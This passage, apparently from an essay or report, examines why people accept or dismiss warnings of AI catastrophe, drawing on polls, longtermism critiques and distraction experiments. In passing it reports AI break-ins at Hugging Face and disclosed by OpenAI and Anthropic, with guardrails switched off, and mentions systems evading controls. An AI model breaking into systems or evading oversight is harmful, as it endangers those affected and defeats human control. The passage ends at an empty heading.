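The suspicion falls on only some of science. Eyal notes that nobody disputes quantum mechanics. He compares science, law and policy to a three-lane motorway. Pure research is in the slow lane, since a physicist can always run another experiment. Law and policy are in the fast lane because they have to reach a decision. Most of the conflict occurs in the middle lane, where research that advises policy must produce usable answers before all the evidence is in. Warnings about AI catastrophe belong there too, because a government that waits for conclusive evidence of loss of control may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

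Eyal also finds a flaw in education, the remedy that the deficit model recommends. Citizens need some education to recognise the real experts. But as they learn more about a subject, they notice more gaps and uncertainties in what the experts tell them and become less willing to accept anything on authority.

One of his examples shows how an expert can win the public's confidence. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused six times to approve the sedative thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe as a treatment for morning sickness. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 newborns. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's power to demand clinical trials. Kelsey had nothing to gain from the drug's success or failure, and events abroad proved her right while there was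 still time for Americans to benefit. Someone who warns of human extinction may also have nothing to gain, but the extinction itself can't prove her right in time to help anyone, because no one would survive it. At most, she can build a record by correctly predicting smaller failures.

### Warnings from people who build AI

The heads of AI companies fail even the first condition. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described how their warnings might serve their interests. Portraying AI as immensely powerful and even dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. That message frightens consumers but appeals to investors. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said such talk was "part fundraising", partly a way for the companies to justify their existence, and perhaps a little ego. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's work by arguing that developers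 who take safety seriously should reach the most advanced systems before more careless rivals do. Investors put $30 billion into the company in February 2026.

Marketing may not be the only motive for the warnings. Paul Keary, who runs a firm that advises executives, told Axios that some of them are genuinely worried. The warnings could also hurt the companies by encouraging voters to demand regulation, and several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. People generally find a statement more credible when it harms the speaker, but it isn't clear whether these warnings help or harm the companies on balance.

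The charges of marketing and hypocrisy also conflict. If Sam Altman doesn't believe that AI could kill everyone and says so to raise money, he is dishonest, and his warning is no evidence of danger. If he does believe it and builds AI anyway, he may be reckless, but his warning is sincere. Listeners can still make both accusations at once, as the farmers did when they accused scientists of conspiracy and ignorance, because they feel that these people are not on their side. Amodei's argument about careless competitors answers the charge of hypocrisy only for someone who already trusts him to be more careful than they are.

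Few Americans do trust such people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had not so much, or 74% in total. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Yet 73% of the same sample were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share of Americans in both would be

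73 + 74 − 100 = 47%.

So at least 47% of Americans, and probably more, distrusted the people who run AI companies and also worried about the danger some of those people warn about. Their distrust evidently did not lead them to dismiss the danger.

People may fear AI without trusting the companies that warn about it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans accept what AI leaders say about the technology destroying humanity. But people could have formed their view of the risk after the Hugging Face break-in, or because they think the companies are reckless. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was just going to let these companies "do whatever they want". She wanted regulation because she didn't trust the companies.

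Distrust of those who give the warning seems to matter when an advocate relies on a chief executive's authority. In dial tests in summer 2026, warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

### Who the elite is

When Americans complain about an elite in connection with AI, they may mean the people building it. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. They showed respondents five statements by public figures, in random order and without the names.

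| Speaker, whose name respondents did not see | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment and show reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and is installing "a rich and powerful elite" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
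| David Sacks, investor and White House AI adviser | The country must clear away red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him (32%). Toscano and Stone report that Hawley's statement and the pope's had the largest surplus of agreement over disagreement. Altman's surplus was 20 points (38% against 18%), so Hawley's must have been larger, which means that fewer than about 24% disagreed with him. Most people still did not endorse Hawley's claim about an elite, and many took no side.

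None of the five statements mentioned extinction, so the survey doesn't show whether people regard those who warn about it as part of the elite. But it suggests a difficulty for Altman or Amodei, because someone who thinks AI is making a small group rich and powerful may hear a warning from a member of that group as one more attempt to decide everybody's future.

People saw the statements without names, so the ranking in the first row reflects only how much they liked the statements, not whether religious leaders make better messengers than technology investors. The pope asked for justice and solidarity, which few people oppose, while Andreessen made a sweeping claim that more people are likely to dispute. Andreessen's statement might have done better or worse with his name on it.

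### Warnings from outside the companies

An obvious reply to the trust view is that many of those who warn about AI don't run AI companies. *FLI Urges Pause; Industry Issues Responsible AI Guidance* describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for halting work on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. More than 800 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the billionaire Richard Branson and Prince Harry. Most of these people would gain little from exaggerating AI's power. But Branson's and Prince Harry's support does little to rebut the complaint that AI risk is an elite concern.

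The funding of AI safety work raises similar suspicions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some advocates have since turned to popular messengers. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Viewers may be more willing to listen to a presenter they already like than to a think tank, though those who notice the sponsorship could question his funding too.

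Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came top, and respondents also trusted international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. The institute reported that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most. It is a campaigning non-profit and had an interest in this result.

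One in five adults in the Bryson Gillette poll trusted nobody. The share was higher, at 30%, among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, which suggests that distrust did not generally lead people to dismiss the danger. It was 35% among people who had never used AI. People who knew most about what AI could already do were also somewhat more likely than average to trust nobody, at 26%, which is consistent with Eyal's argument about education. But the share was 31% among those who said they knew nothing about AI, so distrust did not rise steadily with knowledge.

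Even if scientists rank first among sources on AI, a June 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though views of AI scientists were less politicised. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and likewise found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A professor may therefore be a better messenger than a chief executive, but may not persuade both parties equally.

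Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looks like a test of the trust view. Axios notes that Amodei and many others had issued similar warnings for years, yet Coxon, a junior employee, attracted far more attention. Because he quit a well-paid job, people had less reason to suspect that he was trying to promote the company. But he also spoke weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Axios attributes his impact to his tone and timing. People who viewed his post also did not necessarily believe it.

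Dedicated campaigners can persuade some listeners. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. But people who choose to attend such an event probably aren't very suspicious of the book's message to begin with. Everyone also attended the same event, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the speakers from that of their arguments.

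### The same words from different speakers

If the trust view is right, people should be more likely to believe the same warning when it comes from a disinterested speaker. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by randomly attributing one paragraph about loss of control to Altman, a university professor, an engineer who has just resigned, or nobody. Since the words would be identical, any difference in belief beyond what chance would produce would come from the attribution. People who distrust AI companies should show the largest gap between Altman and the professor. The researchers would need to ask whether people believed the warning as well as whether it concerned them, because Altman's name alone could alarm some people.

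Toscano and Stone did almost the reverse: they varied the words and hid the names. In the dial tests, Engagious replaced the chief executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, so both the evidence and the speaker changed. The polls on trust measure reputations, which may not affect how people judge an actual argument. If an experiment found that listeners rejected the paragraph equally often regardless of who they were told had written it, distrust of the messenger would be a poor explanation, and they might simply have found the argument weak.

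## The view that the dismissal is correct

Some people may dismiss warnings of an AI catastrophe simply because the warnings are wrong. Several philosophers, AI researchers and campaigners hold a version of this view. Most of them think AI already does serious harm to people who have little say in how companies build it, and that talk of extinction makes this harm harder to stop.

Critics of these warnings argue that an AI catastrophe is improbable, that worrying about it serves the powerful, and that the worry distracts from AI's present harms. They often make all three claims at once, but each could be true without the others.

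### Whether anyone knows the odds

In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

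Other critics argue that nobody knows the odds. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) retells a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit drop on its head, decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. The paper notes that forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admitted that actuarial statistics cannot give a small annual probability of AI catastrophe as they can for asteroid strikes. But in the same passage, Yudkowsky wrote that no precise model can rule the catastrophe out either.

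*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to putting any number on the danger. The head of alignment science at Anthropic put the odds of AI killing humanity within ten years above 10%, but this was a personal judgement, unlike a coin's chance of landing heads, which comes from repeated trials. Loi and colleagues worry that such figures look like measurements and impress powerful people. They also accuse both optimists and pessimists of treating superintelligence as inevitable, when citizens and governments could decide whether they want anyone to build it.

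These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate of the risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. Calling it negligible is also a personal judgement, and a government that ignores the risk is acting on that judgement.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 have undermined part of the case that an AI catastrophe is improbable. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Some critics at the time dismissed large language models as "spicy autocorrect". Anyone who thought that AI would never have the skill to carry out such break-ins, or would never do so unless someone told it to, should now think a catastrophe more likely than before.

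Someone who expected people to notice and stop a dangerous system has less reason to change her mind. The companies could still investigate and disclose what had happened, and people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. To cause extinction, a system would also have to resist shutdown, gather resources and defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and none of these incidents came close to that. The incidents supply some of the evidence that Jecker and colleagues found missing, but only about the early steps.

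### Longtermism and the rich

Critics who think concern about catastrophic AI risk serves the powerful often start with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, or even the most important one. The philosopher Émile Torres made an early and angry case against it in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Torres had spent several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found.

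Torres's main target is a type of calculation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill supposed that 10¹⁴ people may live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives,

or a million. By this reasoning, a donor who could either save a million living people or buy that minuscule reduction in risk might as well toss a coin. Torres finds this appalling, and thinks it explains why the idea attracts wealthy people. It excuses them from worrying much about poverty or climate change and tells them they are better people for worrying about something grander. Tallinn, for example, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten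 for superintelligent machines.

Alice Crary, also a philosopher, thinks longtermism has a more basic problem than its calculations. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that longtermists try to judge human welfare from no particular standpoint, and that nobody can recognise an injustice that way. To understand why a flood kills mostly poor people, one has to know who took their land and who profits from keeping them poor. A philosophy that leaves out such questions will never threaten billionaires, and it lets them see themselves as saviours of the world instead of as complicit in its problems. Crary thinks many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but she doesn't consider that a defence.

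Crary is especially persuasive on climate change. Ord argued that environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly and more likely to cause political instability, which could then lead to extinction in other ways. She asks why that should make the environment less urgent. She suspects longtermists prefer the problem of rogue AI because they can address it with tools they already have, without changing the economy.

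However, the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on longtermism. Suppose that the chance of AI killing everyone is 1%, and that only the eight billion people alive today matter. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million,

which is twice the number of civilian deaths that Torres gives for the Second World War. If Torres and Crary are right, longtermists have bad reasons for ranking AI above climate change, but a person who has never heard of longtermism could still have a good reason to fear AI.

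### Eugenics and the race to build AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) extend the attack to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Timnit Gebru is an AI researcher and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that mostly hope technology will transform humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think that the eugenicists' racism and class prejudice persist among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

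The accusation covers many people, though a summary by Globaia notes that it concerns the ideologies driving the race, not everyone associated with them. Some researchers reply that it conflates distinct ideas. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that these researchers also argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

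In their paper, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to stop trying to build a seemingly all-knowing machine and to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. Many people who fear extinction from AI want much the same. The open letter that called for a halt to work on superintelligence could have cited the paper in support.

### Conflicts of interest

Jecker and colleagues make a more modest argument about power. They think AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about the ethics of AI, even if everyone involved is honest. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort someone's judgement about a primary one. Personal loyalties can also distort judgement, often without the person noticing. Jecker and colleagues cite a Stanford report which found that authors with industry ties published 71%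 more on AI ethics than academics did.

Loi and colleagues add that distant dangers are convenient for business. If AI stays under control, an AI company keeps its profits, and if AI kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Worrying about superintelligence therefore costs the company nothing today, whereas a rule against biased hiring software might cost it customers. This is a shrewd observation about talk, but a binding law that stopped companies from training more powerful systems would cost them far more than most rules about bias.

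Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside AI's benefits, its present harms and other threats such as nuclear weapons. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously but rejects focusing only on AGI.

### Who works on the problem and who pays

The best figures on the community's social make-up come from surveys of effective altruism, the movement behind many of the ideas and much of the money in AI safety. Moss and Sleegers, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 2,078 responses to its 2024 survey. About 69% of respondents were men, 26% were women, and 75% were White. Their median age was 31, and almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25 universities. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Charity found that more than 90% had or were working towards a degree or other post-secondary qualification.

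Income is harder to establish, because the 2024 survey didn't ask about it. *EA Survey 2024*, a companion report on geography, mentions high income as an example of a trait that may be over-represented, and 15% of respondents said their main career strategy was to earn money and give it away, which presumably takes a good salary. But there is much stronger evidence that members are well educated than that they are rich. Their politics also fit badly with Torres's picture of a creed for billionaires, since 70% leaned left and under 5% leaned right.

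Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement, and Moss and Sleegers suspect that less committed members are less likely to reply. Effective altruists also work on poverty and animal welfare, so the figures only roughly describe people who work on AI safety.

The donors are a much smaller and richer group than the members. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to found, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to Loi and colleagues. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and he and Tallinn both gave large sums to Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Crary records that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to a related charity, Longview Philanthropy, before his company FTX went bankrupt in November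 2022. She objects that tax exemptions let such donors shape public life with money that voters could otherwise have controlled.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field produces and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary but typical computer science student who gets her friends, her reading and her career plan from the same community. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted.

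Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

None of this shows that the belief is false. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without considering the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. Crary herself says that her objections to longtermism are not fundamentally about its having come from white men at an elite university.

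But a belief's origin can affect how much weight an outsider should give to the people who hold it. Suppose twenty researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Their agreement is impressive if they reached that number independently. But if they read the same book as students, met on the same forum and apply to the same foundation for grants, their estimates are closer to one opinion than twenty. An outsider should then rely less on their agreement and more on the arguments and evidence, though she still has no reason to put the chance at zero.

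A group's make-up can also suggest what it might overlook. Jecker and colleagues argue that when nearly everyone in a discussion has a similar background, the dominant view seems natural because nobody challenges it. They give the example of African ethical traditions that allow people to put family and community first. Someone who grew up with those traditions may find it strange to give people who might live in a million years the same weight as her neighbours.

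Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as a misaligned AI, but think that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that they would need more research to show this. One could begin by asking historians and human rights lawyers to rank the same dangers, and seeing which ones they rank higher than longtermists do.

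The critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny. According to Bristow and colleagues, many researchers who study AI's present harms have struggled to attract attention and funding. They therefore stand to gain from persuading people that existential risk is a distraction. That doesn't refute their view, just as Tallinn's fortune doesn't refute his.

### The distraction hypothesis

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This advice rests on the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms such as biased software, invasions of privacy and misinformation.

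As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future, so it must distract from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk caused the surge in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that extra investment could pay for work on both present harms and existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

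In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis directly with three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

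Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

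The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. If existential risk distracted people from those harms, the changes should be negative. The adjusted P value is the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

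| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
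| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The small increase in the June experiment is probably more reliable, because that experiment was larger and each person rated every statement instead of just one. Hoes and Gilardi also registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if the headlines had no effects, about three of 69 tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance before any correction.

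The only clear effect on people's views of immediate harms came in February, when reading about extinction made them slightly more inclined to think AI could cause such harms. Still, the title claims more than the evidence supports. Failing to find a consistent effect doesn't prove there is none, and Hoes and Gilardi describe their results on immediate harms as mixed.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

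But the experiments measured individuals' concern, and many critics are talking about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The five headlines about extinction that a participant read did not displace other headlines, since the control group read none. However, an editor with one front page, or a ministry with six people working on AI, has to leave something out.

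The evidence from governments' actions is mixed. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Days earlier, however, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Loi and colleagues give an example of how funders gain access. In 2022, Open Philanthropy placed a policy specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich through a fellowship it ran, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The fellowship was a channel of influence, but the example doesn't show which present harm Heinrich would otherwise have worked on. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and laws over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

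### Researchers who reject the choice

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. He used to be academic director of the centre that Tallinn helped to found, so he has ties to one side, but researchers with other starting points have also questioned the division. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others. Bristow and colleagues object even to the labels, because "short-term" problems such as bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and a "long-term" loss of control could do serious damage within a decade.

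*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipating what future systems might do. Papers in both fields raised concerns about a lack of transparency, results that other researchers could not reproduce, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with such shared problems, while being open about disagreements that nobody can resolve. Their sample leaves out blog posts, where much of the debate about AI safety happens, so it may make the two fields look more alike than they are.

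Loi and colleagues doubt that goodwill is enough for the two sides to collaborate. If one side multiplies every risk of extinction by trillions of future lives, no present harm can outweigh that risk, and the other side has nothing to negotiate about. This is a strong objection to collaborating with a strict longtermist, but not to collaborating with someone who fears for people alive today.

Some measures would serve both sides. If a law made companies keep records of what their AI systems do and let outsiders inspect them, a lawyer could use the records to show that software had rejected her client because of his race, and an engineer could search them for signs that a system was evading its controls. But a foundation with one grant left may have to choose between funding the lawyer and funding the engineer. Bristow and colleagues trace many disputes over such choices to disagreement about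 how likely AI is to get out of control.

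## Whether concern about AI differs by class

The abstraction view predicts that class makes little difference to how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. Bourdieu's view predicts that poorer and especially less educated people will rank such dangers lower or more often give no opinion. The trust view predicts a class difference only if some classes are more distrustful than others. If poorer people trust institutions less, they may fear AI more while believing its makers less.

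Most published breakdowns by class measure general worry about AI, which is a poor guide to whether people believe AI could cause human extinction. A lawyer can expect AI to save her hours of work and still think it might wipe out humanity. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, people who often used AI tools were more concerned than non-users that AI would end humanity. Frequent users also tend to be better off, and better-off people more often expect AI to improve their daily lives.

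### General worry

In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and these optimists were disproportionately male and better off. Women and people in the lower income quintiles were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects.

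Two months earlier, a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,562 American adults found a large difference by income in whether people expected AI to do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Among those with household incomes below $50,000, 59% expected more harm and 26% more good, compared with 30% and 60% among those with incomes above $200,000. Only 14% of the richest group never used AI tools, compared with 42% of the poorest.

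Education made less difference than income. In the same poll, 48% of people without a four-year degree expected more harm, compared with 36% of those with one. That 12-point gap is slightly smaller than the 14-point gap between women and men. Comparing the two ends of an income scale will usually give a bigger difference than splitting everyone into two groups by education, but another poll from that spring also showed less difference by education than by income. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results from a survey of 1,067 likely voters, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The share who were "very concerned" about AI was 35% among those with incomes below $50,000 and 24% among those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. By education, it was 33% among those who had stopped at a high school diploma and 32% among those with graduate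 degrees.

This fits poorly with Bourdieu's view that schooling matters more than income, although he was writing about remote questions, not whether AI will cause problems at work. The income gap in the Rasmussen poll also almost disappears when the "somewhat concerned" are included, with totals of 71% in the lower income group and 70% in the higher one. The groups therefore differed more in how strongly they worried than in whether they worried.

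Not every poll finds that poorer people are more worried. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) asked 1,519 American adults whether they felt anxious about the rise of AI. Of those with incomes below $50,000, 45% agreed, compared with 55% of those above $150,000. The gap arose because more of the poorer group chose "neutral" (35%, compared with 24%), while nearly equal shares disagreed (21% and 22%). The richer group was also more likely to be excited about what AI would bring to their lives (52%, compared with 36%).

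Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides on large online surveys, shows a similar pattern. Among white Americans without degrees, 41% were optimistic about AI's future development and 43% were pessimistic. Among those with degrees, 46% were optimistic and 44% pessimistic. The groups differed less in pessimism than in the share who gave neither answer, which was 16% without degrees and 10% with them.

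Hardship alone does not seem to make people pessimistic about AI. In the same slides, 47% of Black Americans were optimistic and 33% were pessimistic, while 46% of Hispanic Americans were optimistic and 36% were pessimistic. Both groups have lower average household incomes than White Americans, but they were more optimistic than White graduates.

### Worry about jobs

Education is a crude measure of class, since a plumber may earn more than a junior lecturer. Working Families Power, a campaign group, used a stricter definition for its 2026 poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic, this definition considered family income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had savings or other security to fall back on if they lost their jobs. Of these voters, 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% worried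 that it could affect their own job, household income or the jobs of people close to them.

The Working Families Power poll included only working-class people, so it cannot show whether they worried more than others. A rough comparison is possible with a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of 6,594 Americans of all classes, in which 56% were concerned about someone in their family losing a job to AI within the next year. The Working Families Power figure was six points higher, but its question was broader and had no deadline, which would tend to raise the figure anyway. The difference is therefore no evidence that working-class voters were unusually worried.

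In Britain, non-graduates are more likely than graduates to name job displacement among AI's greatest risks to society, but graduates worry more about their own jobs. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey by a government body, asked 4,225 adults in August 2023 to choose up to three of the greatest risks that AI posed to society, and 48% of non-graduates chose job displacement, compared with 41% of graduates. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) asked workers about their own jobs in April 2026, and 45% of graduates were worried, compared with 34% of non-graduates.

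Both results make sense if people are reacting to their circumstances. Non-graduates may have more to fear from unemployment in general, while office work looked especially exposed to AI by 2026. The graduates who worried about their own jobs had a practical concern rather than a purely intellectual one.

### Loss of control

Questions about people losing control of AI are a better test of the competing explanations, because that danger is remote from daily life. The most detailed breakdown is in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI)'s tables for a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. AIPI campaigns for stronger rules on AI.

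| Statement | Agree, with a degree | Agree, without | Not sure, with a degree | Not sure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should address it | 86% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 85% | 81% | 9% | 11% |
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 87% | 85% | 7% | 9% |

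More than four-fifths of each group agreed with every statement. The four-point gap in agreement on the first statement could easily be chance, because AIPI's margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample implies a margin of about 6.5 points for the difference between the two groups. Among people without degrees, 6% disagreed that control was at risk, compared with 7% of graduates.

The wording probably inflated agreement in both groups. The first statement combines a claim about danger with a demand that Congress act, so voters who thought the danger was slight but wanted Congress to monitor it might well have agreed. Also, few people would oppose an off switch.

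A choice between two policies is more revealing. One would temporarily ban building AI more powerful than today's until research showed it would be safe, and the other would let companies continue under compulsory safety measures. Among people without degrees, 25% chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates, a statistically significant difference. If people without degrees regarded dangerous AI as a fantasy, they should have been less willing than graduates to stop companies from building it.

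The evidence supports Bourdieu's prediction about people who give no opinion better, though only partly. On each of 21 questions about AI in the poll, people without degrees were more likely to answer "not sure". The same people answered all the questions, so the 21 results are not independent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. It matches the neutral answers that Verasight got from poorer people and the missing answers in Blue Rose's figures.

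If remoteness caused this uncertainty, though, the gap should be widest on the most remote questions. Across the three statements about control, the gap in "not sure" answers averaged 2.7 points. Across the other 18 questions, most of which concerned regulation, it averaged 5.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives

2.7 − 5.5 = −2.8 percentage points,

when Bourdieu's theory, applied to remoteness, would lead one to expect a positive number. The widest gap, nine points, was on whether the government should review AI models before their release or leave testing mostly to companies.

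The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the statements about control were a sentence or two long, while many of the policy questions summarised arguments for and against. A tired respondent might give up on those. But people may also treat loss of control as a moral question that anyone can answer, like Bourdieu's question about how to bring up girls, and the details of regulation as a matter for specialists. If so, Bourdieu could be right about who feels entitled to an opinion, and the mistake would be to assume that AI catastrophe is a subject that makes people feel unqualified.

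There is less British evidence on this point. In the CDEI survey, 34% of people chose humans losing control of AI as one of the greatest risks, compared with 45% who chose job displacement. The survey's discussion of how groups differed on these risks covers jobs, mental health and bias, but not loss of control. The results are also harder to interpret because people could choose only three risks, so a non-graduate who chose jobs had fewer choices left for other risks.

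### Human survival

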